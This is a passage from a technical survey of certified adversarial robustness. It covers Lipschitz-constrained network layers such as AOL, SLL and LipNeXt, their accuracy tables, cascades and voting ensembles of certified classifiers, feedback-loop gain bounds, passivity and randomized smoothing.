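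The absolute value function is a simple example of how much ReLU can limit a network's slope. Suppose a network has one input number and one hidden ReLU layer, and both weight vectors have length 1. Units with positive incoming weights determine the slope far to the right, and those with negative incoming weights determine the slope far to the left. The sizes of these two slopes add up to at most 1, so the steepest V-shaped function the network can produce is $|x|/2$.

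MaxMin, which sorts the units in pairs with the larger value first, does better. Wherever the order of a pair is fixed, it only rearranges numbers, so it preserves the gradient norm. With MaxMin, a network with the same weight norms computes $|x|$ exactly:

$$x \;\to\; \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}(x, -x) \;\to\; \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}(|x|, -|x|) \;\to\; |x|.$$

GroupSort extends this to larger groups of units. According to Brau and colleagues, Anil and colleagues proved that networks of norm-limited linear layers and GroupSort can approximate any Lipschitz function with a single output. The proof is for the $\ell_\infty$ norm and doesn't carry over directly to Euclidean certificates.

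### The main constructions

Parseval networks, an early design, add a penalty to the training loss for each weight matrix:

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\|W^\top W - I\|_F^2,$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The penalty pulls every singular value towards 1. But it competes with the rest of the loss, so the matrices end up only close to orthogonal, and a layer's constant may exceed 1. Brau and colleagues point out that a gradient step on this penalty alone, with the right step size, replaces each singular value $s$ by $s(3 - s^2)/2$. Starting from 0.5, four steps give 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999, so repeating the step is also a way to compute an orthogonal matrix.

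Most later designs build the orthogonal matrix from a matrix $\theta$ that gradient descent can change freely. Let $A = \theta - \theta^\top$, so that $A^\top = -A$. Then both

$$\exp(A) = I + A + \tfrac{1}{2}A^2 + \cdots \qquad \text{and} \qquad (I - A)(I + A)^{-1}$$

are orthogonal. The second formula is the Cayley transform. In two dimensions $A$ contains a single free number $a$. The exponential is then a rotation by $a$ radians, and the Cayley transform is a rotation by $2\arctan a$. Another design, BRO, uses the reflection $I - 2\theta(\theta^\top\theta)^{-1}\theta^\top$.

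Convolutions need an extra step, because an orthogonal kernel matrix doesn't make the convolution orthogonal. A Fourier transform splits a convolution that wraps around at the image's edges into one small matrix per frequency, and the convolution is orthogonal if all of these matrices are. Each such layer then has to compute a Fourier transform and its inverse, even after training.

Almost-orthogonal layers (AOL) avoid matrix inverses and only rescale the columns of $\theta$:

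$$W = \theta D^{-1/2}, \qquad D_{ii} = \sum_j |\theta^\top\theta|_{ij}.$$

For the matrix with rows $(3, 0)$ and $(4, 5)$ from the first section, $\theta^\top\theta$ has rows $(25, 20)$ and $(20, 25)$, so both entries of $D$ are 45. Dividing by $\sqrt{45}$ turns the singular values $\sqrt{45}$ and $\sqrt{5}$ into 1 and $1/3$. The layer is 1-Lipschitz, but it shrinks vectors in one direction to a third of their length. If the columns of $\theta$ are perpendicular, the rescaled matrix is exactly orthogonal.

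Convex potential layers (CPL) add their input back, as residual blocks do:

$$h \mapsto h - \frac{2}{\|W\|_2^2}\, W\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

With a single unit and $W = 1$, the layer computes $h - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h) = -|h|$. The rule for sums would give a bound of $1 + 2 = 3$, but the true Lipschitz constant is 1, because the slope is 1 or $-1$ everywhere except at $h = 0$. Brau and colleagues cite a proof by Murari and colleagues that residual ReLU networks with constant 1 can approximate any single-output function with constant 1 on a bounded region.

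SDP-based Lipschitz layers (SLL) replace the shared factor $\|W\|_2^2$ with a separate scale for each unit:

$$h \mapsto h - 2WT^{-1}\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b), \qquad T_{ii} = \sum_j |W^\top W|_{ij}\,\frac{q_j}{q_i},$$

where training also adjusts the positive numbers $q_i$. This choice makes $T - W^\top W$ positive semidefinite. If $\Delta h$ is the change in the layer's input, and $\Delta v$ and $\Delta z$ are the changes in what the units receive and put out, it follows that

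$$\|\Delta h - 2WT^{-1}\Delta z\|^2 \le \|\Delta h\|^2 - 4\sum_i \frac{\Delta z_i(\Delta v_i - \Delta z_i)}{T_{ii}}.$$

The slope inequality for ReLU makes every term of the sum nonnegative, so the layer never increases the distance between two inputs. The separate scales matter when the units' weights differ greatly in size. If $W$ is diagonal with entries 10 and 1, CPL turns the second coordinate into $h_2 - 0.02\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h_2)$, which is almost linear. SLL with equal $q_i$ turns both coordinates into $-|h_i|$.

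Sandwich layers place the activation function between two matrices:

$$h \mapsto \sqrt{2}\,A^\top \Psi\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\sqrt{2}\,\Psi^{-1}Bh + b\big), \qquad AA^\top + BB^\top = I.$$

Here $\Psi$ is a diagonal matrix of positive scales, and a Cayley transform produces $A$ and $B$. Even when $\Psi = I$, the product of the two spectral norms can be as high as 2, but the slope inequality again gives a Lipschitz bound of 1. Every choice of these matrices satisfies the LipSDP inequality, so gradient descent can train certified networks without a semidefinite solver.

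Using a solver during training takes much more computation. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) describes a method whose semidefinite step takes time proportional to the cube of the number of activation units. For larger networks, the method uses a separate inequality for each layer. The best value each inequality can give is the square of that layer's spectral norm, so the combined bound is again the product of the layers' spectral norms.

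### LipNeXt

The strongest recent results come from Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*. They argue that computing an orthogonal matrix from free parameters at every training step had kept certified networks small. LipNeXt instead starts with orthogonal matrices and updates them by

$$W_{\text{new}} = W\exp(A),$$

where the optimiser computes a small matrix $A$ with $A^\top = -A$. The product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so $W$ never leaves the set. Because each step is small, the first few terms of the exponential series are usually enough. For the smallest steps LipNeXt uses $I + A + A^2/2$, which changes lengths by less than one part in a million. Once per epoch it replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove the accumulated error.

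LipNeXt also has no convolutions. Hu and colleagues looked for convolutions that act on one channel at a time and preserve every distance, and concluded that the kernel must have a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or $-1$. Such a convolution only shifts the image and perhaps flips its sign. The reason is that the kernel has to be perpendicular to every shifted copy of itself. With two or more nonzero entries, some shift lines up only the first with the last, and their product isn't zero. (This assumes that the kernel is less than about half as wide as the image, which Hu and colleagues don't state. On a row of four pixels that wraps around, the kernel $\tfrac12(1, 1, 1, -1)$ preserves every distance too.)

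LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one pixel, in four directions, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Its activation function takes the absolute value of some channels and leaves the rest unchanged. When it takes the absolute value of half the channels, it is equivalent to MaxMin up to a rotation before and after. Removing the shifts lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%, because the network could no longer combine neighbouring pixels.

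### Certified accuracy

The comparison by Hu and colleagues covers most of these constructions. All radii are Euclidean, with colour values between 0 and 1. A radius of 36/255, or 0.14, lets an attacker change one colour value by 36 brightness steps, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about two-thirds of a step. The networks in the last two rows were also trained on images from a generative model. BRONet is a convolutional network built from BRO reflections.

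| CIFAR-10 model | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21M | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| AOL | 136M | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| CPL | 236M | 78.5% | 64.4% | 48.0% | 33.0% |
| SLL | 236M | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| BRONet | 68M | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64M | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
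| LipNeXt | 256M | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet, generated data | 68M | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, generated data | 512M | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Without generated data, AOL and SLL beat LipNeXt at the largest radius, even though their clean accuracy is far lower. Part of this probably comes from the training loss. A network with constant 1 still has to learn to produce wide margins, and the loss determines how wide. A simple choice is the hinge loss

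$$\max\big(0,\ \sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon - M(x)\big),$$

where $M$ is the lead of the correct class. It stops pushing once an image has a certified radius of $\varepsilon$. Brau and colleagues explain that the loss introduced with AOL has a temperature setting, and that raising it improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy.

On harder datasets the certified share is much smaller:

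| Dataset and radius | Model | Parameters | Generated data | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 36/255 | BRONet | 68M | yes | 61.6% | 49.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 512M | yes | 63.6% | 55.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | BRONet | 75M | no | 41.2% | 29.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 256M | no | 45.5% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | BRONet | 86M | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% |
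| ImageNet, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 2B | no | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, 1 | LiResNet | 51M | no | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| ImageNet, 1 | LipNeXt | 2B | no | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Hu and colleagues present LipNeXt's ImageNet results as gains of 3 points at radius 36/255 and 8 points at radius 1. At 36/255, LipNeXt gains only half a point over BRONet with generated data, though it is more than 20 times larger. At radius 1, LipNeXt has 2 billion parameters and the model it is compared with has 51 million. In a separate test of model size on 400 ImageNet classes, increasing the width from 1,024 to 4,096, which multiplies the parameters by 16, raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%.

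Hu and colleagues also trained a separate LipNeXt model for each of the two radii in the ImageNet rows, so no single model in the table has both 57.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at radius 1.

For comparison, Brau and colleagues give 74% as the best uncertified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, the share of images still classified correctly under the strongest known attacks. They don't state the norm or the radius, so we can't subtract the certified figures from it to find how much accuracy is lost by requiring a proof. That model trained on 300 million generated images, and by the scaling law they cite, reaching a plateau of about 90% would take around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations.

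More training data also helps certified networks. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 study in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified robust accuracy, and they report gains of up to 8% from generated images. With generated images, the certified accuracy of the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt at radius 36/255 rose from 73.2% to 79.2%. Without them, going from 64 to 256 million parameters lowered certified accuracy at the two larger radii, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. But each further 5% would require doubling the data again, and Brau and colleagues doubt that this can continue indefinitely.

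All of these figures assume that each layer's constant is exactly 1. LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, a number format with only two to three significant digits, and Brau and colleagues warn that the constant then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. If rounding raised the constant of each of 32 layers to 1.001, the certified radii would be about 3% too large.

### Penalising the product instead

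Kuang and colleagues question whether layers need such constraints at all. They leave the weights free, add the product bound to the training loss and let training find weights for which the bound is small. The loss becomes

$$\text{loss} + \mu\,\hat K,$$

where $\hat K$ is the product bound. At regular intervals they multiply $\mu$ by $\hat K / L^*$, with $L^*$ the target bound, so the penalty grows while the bound is too high and relaxes once it is below the target.

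They also replace ReLU with a pair of functions, sending each unit's value $v$ to $(\cos v, \sin v)$. The slopes are $-\sin v$ and $\cos v$, and their squares always add up to 1. The activation function therefore preserves every small change in its input, and no unit can go dead. It removes the problem with biases as well, because

$$w\sin(x + b) = (w\sin b)\cos x + (w\cos b)\sin x.$$

The bias is now part of the weights, so the product bound can account for it. For example, $\sin(x) + \sin(x + \pi)$ is always zero, but the product bound is 2 with ordinary sine units. In the new form, both weights are zero, so the bound is also zero.

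Kuang and colleagues trained MNIST classifiers at ten target bounds from 10 to 100 and compared the training loss. Their method had the lowest loss at seven of the bounds, and CPL did at the three smallest.

| Target bound | Sandwich | CPL | Penalised product, ReLU | Penalised product, cosine and sine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $4.4 \times 10^{-4}$ | $3.1 \times 10^{-4}$ | $3.3 \times 10^{-3}$ | $5.5 \times 10^{-4}$ |
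| 16.7 | $4.2 \times 10^{-5}$ | $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$ | $3.2 \times 10^{-4}$ | $3.7 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 27.8 | $4.9 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2.0 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1.7 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| 100 | $2.1 \times 10^{-8}$ | $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$ | $8.4 \times 10^{-9}$ |

At a bound of 100, even the ReLU version beats Sandwich, so the penalty alone works well when the bound is large. At a bound of 10, the ReLU version's loss is six times that of the cosine and sine version, so the activation function matters more when the bound is small.

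The test provides little evidence about certified robustness. The networks had only 100 units per hidden layer, and every method's test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% at every bound. The comparison also left out the sorting activations because they took too long to run.

Training loss also exaggerates the differences. When one rival class dominates, a loss of $8.4 \times 10^{-9}$ corresponds to a lead of about 18.6, and Sandwich's $2.1 \times 10^{-8}$ to about 17.7, only 5% less. Dividing the lead by $\sqrt{2}$ times the bound gives a rough certified radius, which is about 0.13 for the best method at a bound of 100 but 0.57 for CPL at a bound of 10. Kuang and colleagues' method therefore wins by the most at bounds that do not give the largest certificates.

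Their second experiment is stronger evidence. They trained networks with a constant of at most 1 to compress MNIST digits and reconstruct them, and this time they included MaxMin and full sorting. The cosine and sine network's error was 12% to 24% below that of principal component analysis, the best linear method. None of the other networks did noticeably better than the linear method. (The constant of 1 holds in a norm that each network learned, not in ordinary Euclidean distance.)

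The *LipNeXt* comparison supports the broader point that a penalty can compete with built-in constraints. With generated data, an 83-million-parameter network trained with a penalty on its Lipschitz bound reached 78.1% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, against 78.3% for BRO and 76.4% to 78.2% for four other orthogonal designs and SLL. This network used ordinary training at a realistic size, but it did not use the cosine and sine functions, which still need a similar test.

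### Transformers

Self-attention, the central operation of a transformer, replaces each token's vector with a weighted average over all tokens, and the weights depend on products of the token vectors. A small case shows why no global Lipschitz constant exists. Let the tokens be single numbers $q$, $t$ and $-t$, and let the score between two tokens be their product. At $q = 0$ all three weights are equal and the first token's output is 0. Its slope with respect to $q$ is

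$$\frac{1 + 2t^2}{3},$$

which is 67 for $t = 10$ and about 6,700 for $t = 100$. A small change in $q$ moves the weight from one distant token to the other, and the effect is larger the further apart they are. Layer normalisation, another standard component, has a similar problem, since it amplifies changes without limit when a token's entries are almost equal.

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, removed layer normalisation and changed the other parts. In a network of $N$ layers, they replaced the residual sum $x + \text{block}(x)$ with the weighted average

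$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,x + \frac{1}{N}\,\text{block}(x).$$

If a residual block has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the average of its input and output has a bound of 1, whereas the ordinary sum has a bound of 2. Attention has a constant of 1 with respect to its queries, keys and values if the scores are divided by the vector dimension $d$ instead of the usual $\sqrt{d}$ and all three inputs have norm at most 1. The norm here is the root mean square of a token's entries, maximized over all tokens.

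The attention bound holds only for inputs of limited size, so Newhouse and colleagues first bound how large the values in each layer can get and then multiply the local bounds. After every training step, they adjust the weights to keep their norm within a chosen limit, because larger weights allow larger values, which loosen the attention bound in every later layer.

This worked well on a small scale. A transformer trained on Shakespeare's works reached 60% accuracy at predicting the next token with a bound below 2. Its loss was lower than that of a published baseline, though Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may have been poorly tuned. At 145 million parameters, on text from the internet, the results were much worse:

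| Model | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Weight norms up to 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| Weight norms up to 8 | $10^{110}$ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| Weight norms up to 16 | $10^{264}$ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |

Matching the baseline required four times as many tokens and a Lipschitz bound of $10^{264}$, which is too large to certify anything. The bound is probably very loose. Newhouse and colleagues take the small activations as a sign that the network operates far from the worst case, but small activations don't prove that the true Lipschitz constant is small. For example, $\sin(1000x)$ never exceeds 1, but its slope reaches 1,000. The constraints did make training more stable, since the same architecture diverged without them.

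A bound of 10 wouldn't be a text certificate either, because it limits the effect of small changes to token vectors, while an attacker who edits text replaces whole words or characters. Brau and colleagues describe a first attempt to certify language classifiers against a limited number of text edits. As of October 2026, they knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They consider Lipschitz bounds in transformers more useful for stable training than for certificates. LipNeXt doesn't use attention. It takes its overall layout from LiResNet, an earlier certified network, and borrows from transformer-era image models the idea that a very simple operation can mix information between positions. It uses fixed shifts for this, so every layer keeps its Lipschitz constant of 1.

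## Routing, fallback and feedback between models

A model's gain is a Lipschitz bound from its input to its output. When models run one after another, their gains multiply. This rule assumes that every input passes through the same models, but in many systems the model that answers depends on the input. A router may send hard inputs to a larger model, or a second model may take over when the first has low confidence. A small change to the input can then switch the system to a different model.

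Suppose one model always outputs 0 and another always outputs 1, and a router uses the first for $x < 0$ and the second otherwise. Both models have a Lipschitz constant of 0, but the system jumps from 0 to 1 at $x = 0$ and has no finite Lipschitz constant.

Blending the two outputs removes the jump. If a router gives weight $g(x)$ to model $A$ and $1 - g(x)$ to model $B$, the blend has the Lipschitz bound

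$$\max(L_A, L_B) + L_g D,$$

where $L_g$ is the router's own Lipschitz bound and $D$ is the largest distance between the two models' outputs. The more sharply the router switches, the larger $L_g$ has to be, and an all-or-nothing router has no finite $L_g$.

### A cascade with false certificates

*On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) studies a popular way of combining certified classifiers. A cascade runs its member classifiers in a fixed order and returns the first answer that has a certificate for a chosen radius. If no member has a certificate, the cascade returns the last member's answer. The cascade counts as certified whenever any member is.

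This rule is wrong, and two classifiers on a line give a counterexample. The required radius is 1. Model $A$ answers red below $-0.3$ and blue above it, and model $B$ answers red below 2 and blue above it. Both certifiers are exact. At $x = 0$, $A$ is only 0.3 from its boundary and gets no certificate, so the cascade moves on to $B$, which is certified red. At $x = 0.8$, $A$ is 1.1 from its boundary and is certified blue. The cascade therefore certifies red at 0 for a radius of 1, but answers blue at 0.8, which is within that radius. It also certifies red at 0.69 and blue at 0.71, each for a radius of 1.

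Both members' certificates are true. $B$ predicts red everywhere within 1 of the starting point, but the cascade doesn't return $B$'s prediction at 0.8. Mangal and colleagues use a counterexample with this structure to prove that a cascade's certifier can be unsound even when every member's certifier is sound.

They also work out which members can cause the failure. Suppose the cascade answers red at $x$. A member that also answers red at $x$ can't be certified blue at a nearby $x'$, because that certificate would also cover $x$. The failure comes from members that disagree at $x$, or from the last member, which answers without a certificate when all the others fail to certify. So the cascade's certificate is valid if all members agree at $x$ and the last one is certified there. But the last member alone would then certify the same input, so this check can't raise certified accuracy above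 that of the last member.

Mangal and colleagues measured the problem by attacking 15 cascades that Wong and colleagues had trained and released in 2018. The attack searches for a nearby input at which a disagreeing member is the first to be certified, or at which the cascade falls back on a wrong answer from the last member. Depending on the cascade, it broke between 2.70% and 88.87% of the certificates on correctly classified test images. The table shows five of the cascades.

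| Dataset and radius | Certified accuracy claimed | Share of these certificates broken | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy of best member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, $\ell_\infty$, 0.1 | 96.33% | 88.71% | 11.17% | 95.54% |
| MNIST, $\ell_\infty$, 0.3 | 65.41% | 88.87% | 7.67% | 56.21% |
| MNIST, $\ell_2$, 1.58 | 74.50% | 51.95% | 35.81% | 43.96% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 2/255 | 64.87% | 10.47% | 58.15% | 52.65% |
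| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 36/255 | 58.72% | 2.70% | 57.17% | 50.26% |

In the first row, the best member alone has a certified accuracy of 95.54%, so the cascade made the system far less robust. Mangal and colleagues write that a cascade's accuracy under attack is almost always below the certified accuracy of its best member, but their results show this for only 7 of the 15 cascades, none of them on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on true robust accuracy, though, since a stronger attack may find more failures. For the cascade in the second row, a slower version of the attack lowered accuracy from 7.67% to 4.93%.

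A cascade is sound when its members are different verifiers for the same classifier, because one valid proof is then enough. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki and Adibi (2026) start with a fast verifier and use a slower one only if the first fails. On an MNIST network, the cascade certified 36% of inputs in 72 minutes, while the slower verifier alone took 156 minutes and certified 22%, because it often failed to converge. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) applies the idea separately to each rival class. Different verifiers may rule out different rivals, and their proofs together still show that the network's answer can't change.

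### Voting

Mangal and colleagues' own repair is to let every member vote. Each member has a fixed weight, and the label with the most weight wins. The ensemble is certified for label $y$ if

$$V_{\text{cert}}(y) > V_{\text{uncert}} + V_{\text{cert}}(j) \quad \text{for every other label } j.$$

Here $V_{\text{cert}}(y)$ is the total weight of members certified for $y$, and $V_{\text{uncert}}$ is the total weight of uncertified members, whatever they answer.

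The proof covers the worst case within the radius. Certified members keep their votes, whether for $y$ or for another label, but the uncertified members may all switch to the same rival. The condition ensures that $y$ still wins.

Suppose an ensemble has five members with equal votes, of which three are certified for cat, one is certified for dog and one is uncertified. The ensemble is certified because 3 is more than $1 + 1$, the uncertified and dog votes combined. If one of the cat votes loses its certificate, the comparison becomes 2 against $2 + 1$, and the ensemble loses its certificate too, although its answer is still cat.

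A voting ensemble has to run and certify every member on every input, whereas a cascade can stop early. Voting also needs members that succeed on many of the same inputs. Mangal and colleagues give an example with three equally weighted members, each certified and correct on 50 of 100 inputs. If exactly two members succeed on each of 75 inputs, the ensemble is certified and correct on all 75. This is the maximum, because each certified and correct answer requires at least two members to succeed, and the three members have only 150 successes in total.

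Mangal and colleagues tested voting with equal and learned weights on 23 sets of trained members, and neither ever beat the certified accuracy of the best single member. Wong and colleagues had trained each later member only on inputs that the earlier ones couldn't certify, so the members rarely succeeded on the same inputs. On one MNIST set, equal voting certified 0.01% of images, although the best member certified 95.54%. The learned weights put almost all the weight on one member, so the ensemble did little more than select a model. When Mangal and colleagues trained three members independently on all the data, the members were too similar for voting to help. On CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean radius of 36/255, equal voting certified 37.07%, against 46.05% for the best member.

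Weights can also depend on how reliable each member is. *CEAR* (2026) compares ways of combining classifiers that are certified by adding noise. It reports that agreement between members matters most at small radii, and that giving more weight to members that stay reliable under heavy noise helps at larger radii.

### Certifying the route

Another repair still has one model answer each input, but proves that the router's choice of model can't change within the certified radius. If the router's choice is fixed within radius $R_{\text{route}}$ and the chosen model's answer is fixed within radius $R_{\text{model}}$, the system's answer is fixed within the smaller of the two radii.

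This also gives the correct certificate for the two classifiers on a line. At $x = 0$, $A$ has a certified radius of 0.3. Moving the input by a distance $d$ can raise that radius by at most $d$, so $A$ stays below the required radius of 1 for any move shorter than 0.7. The cascade therefore uses $B$ for all such moves, and $B$'s prediction stays the same up to a distance of 2. The cascade's certified radius is 0.7, the distance at which its prediction changes. The argument works whenever a member's radius can't grow faster than the input moves, as with radii computed from a global Lipschitz bound.

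In *Certify or Predict*, Müller, Balunovic and Vechev (2021) used a selector to choose between a certified network and a more accurate network without certificates. On CIFAR-10, their system had a clean accuracy of 90.1% and a certified accuracy of 27.5% for changes of up to 2/255 per pixel. An input has a certificate only if the selector provably chooses the certified network under every allowed change.

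Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Accurate*, extended this design to ImageNet using randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of an input and gives certificates that hold with a stated probability. Their selector measures how evenly the certified network spreads its probability over the classes. If the spread is below a threshold, the certified network answers. If the selector's choice is too close to call, the system answers only when both networks agree. Raising the threshold sends more inputs to the certified network:

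| Threshold | Clean accuracy | Inputs provably routed to the certified network at radius 1 | Certified accuracy at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 80.0% | 31.8% | 28.2% |
| 0.3 | 68.8% | 62.8% | 39.2% |
| 1.0 | 57.2% | 100% | 42.2% |

At a threshold of 0.1, the system keeps most of the accurate network's clean accuracy but loses a third of the certified network's certified accuracy. The selector works well, since about 89% of the inputs that provably go to the certified network get a correct, certified answer. For the other inputs, an attacker is up against an ordinary network with no robustness guarantee.

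In *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Jeong and Shin (2023) built a sound cascade from smoothed classifiers with different noise levels. It starts with the noisiest, which can certify the largest radii, and moves to a less noisy one whenever no class gets more than half the votes. The certificate has to cover the skipped classifiers as well as the one that answers. Anywhere within the radius, a skipped classifier may keep abstaining or start giving the same label as the one that answers, but it must not give a rival label more than half the votes.

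For example, suppose the skipped classifier has noise level 1 and gives no rival label more than 30% of the votes. By the standard smoothing formula, no rival can reach half the votes within a distance of 0.52 from the input. If the classifier that answers has noise level 0.25 and gives its label 99% of the votes, its radius is 0.58. The cascade's certified radius is the smaller of the two, 0.52.

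On ImageNet, a single classifier with noise level 1 was correct and certified at radius 0 for 30.6% of images, and adding the two less noisy classifiers raised this to 69.0%. But at radius 0.5 the cascade certified 42.4%, while the classifier with noise level 0.25 certified 61.4% on its own. A classifier that the cascade skips can still reduce the certified radius, and a noisy classifier that is confidently wrong ends the cascade before it reaches a more accurate one. In a test on CIFAR-10, cascading reduced low-confidence errors from 43.8% to 5.0% but raised confident errors from 7.6% to 14.5%.

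### Feedback loops

The rule that gains multiply also fails when models form a loop. Let $f$ turn an input into an output $y$, and let a second model $h$ turn $y$ into a correction that the system adds to the original input $u$:

$$y = f(u + h(y)).$$

Let $f$ and $h$ have Lipschitz bounds $L_1$ and $L_2$, and compare two inputs $u$ and $u'$ with outputs $y$ and $y'$. Applying the bound on $f$ and then the bound on $h$ gives

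$$\|y - y'\| \le L_1\big(\|u - u'\| + L_2\|y - y'\|\big).$$

The output difference appears on both sides. Moving it to the left and dividing by $1 - L_1L_2$ gives

$$\|y - y'\| \le \frac{L_1}{1 - L_1L_2}\,\|u - u'\|.$$

The division is valid only if $L_1L_2 < 1$. In that case, the loop also has exactly one solution for each $u$. The system can find it by starting from any $y$ and repeating the loop, because each pass multiplies the remaining error by at most $L_1L_2$.

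With $L_1 = 0.9$ and $L_2 = 1.0$, neither model amplifies changes by itself, but the loop can amplify a change in $u$ by a factor of up to $0.9/0.1 = 9$. The bound is exact if $f$ multiplies its input by 0.9 and $h$ returns its input unchanged, since $y = 0.9(u + y)$ has the solution $y = 9u$.

If $L_1L_2 = 1.1$, the inequality gives no bound for the loop, but we can still bound a fixed number of rounds. With $u$ unchanged, a difference in the starting $y$ can grow by a factor of 1.1 per round, or about 117 over 50 rounds. If $u$ changes, the change has a new effect in every round. With $L_1 = 1.1$ and $L_2 = 1$, the difference after 50 rounds is at most about 1,280 times the change in $u$. If the product is 0.9 and $u$ is unchanged, a difference in the starting $y$ shrinks to at most about 0.5% of its original size after 50 rounds.

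Loose Lipschitz bounds therefore do more harm in a loop than in a series, where doubling one model's bound halves the certified radius. A loop with $L_1 = 0.5$ and $L_2 = 1$ has an amplification of at most 1, but if the best available proof gives only $L_1 \le 1$, the bound on $L_1 L_2$ is 1 and the guarantee is lost.

Control engineers call this kind of result the small-gain theorem. George Zames proved in 1966 that a loop of two stable systems is stable if the product of their gains is below 1. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It doesn't account for whether the feedback reinforces or opposes a change, just as the product bound doesn't account for whether neighbouring layers stretch the same direction.

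### Passivity

Passivity takes the direction of the feedback into account. In an electrical circuit, a passive component can absorb or store energy but can't generate it. If the component starts with no stored energy, the sum over time of $v \cdot z$, where $v$ is the input and $z$ the output, is never negative.

In the standard feedback arrangement, the first component receives $v_1 = r - z_2$, where $r$ is the outside input and $z_2$ is the second component's output. The second receives $v_2 = z_1$. Then

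$$r \cdot z_1 = (v_1 + z_2)\cdot z_1 = v_1 \cdot z_1 + v_2 \cdot z_2.$$

If both components are passive, the sum of the right-hand side over time is never negative, so the loop is passive too. The proof puts no limit on either gain, and adding more such loops doesn't weaken passivity.

Passivity alone doesn't limit amplification, since multiplying by 1,000 is passive, but a stronger version does. If the first component always satisfies $v_1 \cdot z_1 \ge \delta\|z_1\|^2$ for some $\delta > 0$, its gain is at most $1/\delta$, and the same calculation shows that the loop's gain is also at most $1/\delta$. For example, if both components multiply by 100, the product of their gains is 10,000, far too large for the small-gain theorem, but $\delta = 1/100$ gives a bound of 100 for the loop. The true gain is about 0.01, because the feedback cancels almost all of the input. To compare two runs of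 a system, one applies the same conditions to the differences between the runs. ReLU then satisfies the stronger version with $\delta = 1$, which is the slope inequality behind LipSDP.

Few pairs of models meet these conditions. The first model's input and output must have the same number of entries, and the system must subtract the feedback. Passive components placed in series can also form a system that isn't passive. A rotation by 60° is passive, but two in a row make a rotation by 120°, for which $v \cdot z$ is negative.

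Models that take turns have a further problem, because each responds to the other's previous output and a delay isn't passive. Suppose $f$ multiplies by 1.1 and the system subtracts its output from the next input. The equation $y = 1.1(u - y)$ has the solution $y \approx 0.52u$, but a system that updates one step at a time moves away from it. The error changes sign and grows by 10% each round, reaching about 117 times its initial size after 50 rounds.

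## Probabilistic certificates for pipelines

The rules for series, routing and feedback all start from a Lipschitz bound on each model. Large models rarely have a useful one, and an abrupt router has none. Randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an input, doesn't need such bounds. But it requires many more runs, and its certificate has a small chance of being false.

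### From a vote to a radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the standard guarantee. Let $f$ be any classifier, and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number in the input $x$. The smoothed classifier returns the answer that $f$ gives most often under this noise. If that answer has a share of at least $p > 1/2$, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer at every input within a Euclidean distance of

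$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$.

Nobody can compute the exact share for a large network, so the certifier estimates it. It first runs $f$ on 100 noisy copies of the input to pick a candidate answer. It then draws 100,000 fresh copies and counts how often the candidate comes up. Reusing the first 100 copies would tend to overestimate the share, because the certifier chose the candidate for its high count there. The certifier uses the new count to compute a lower confidence bound $p$, which has at most a 0.1% chance of exceeding the true share. If $p$ is at most 1/2, the certifier abstains.

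Suppose 99,000 of the 100,000 copies give the answer "cat". The lower bound is then about 0.989, and with $\sigma = 0.25$ the certified radius is $0.25 \times 2.29$, or about 0.57.

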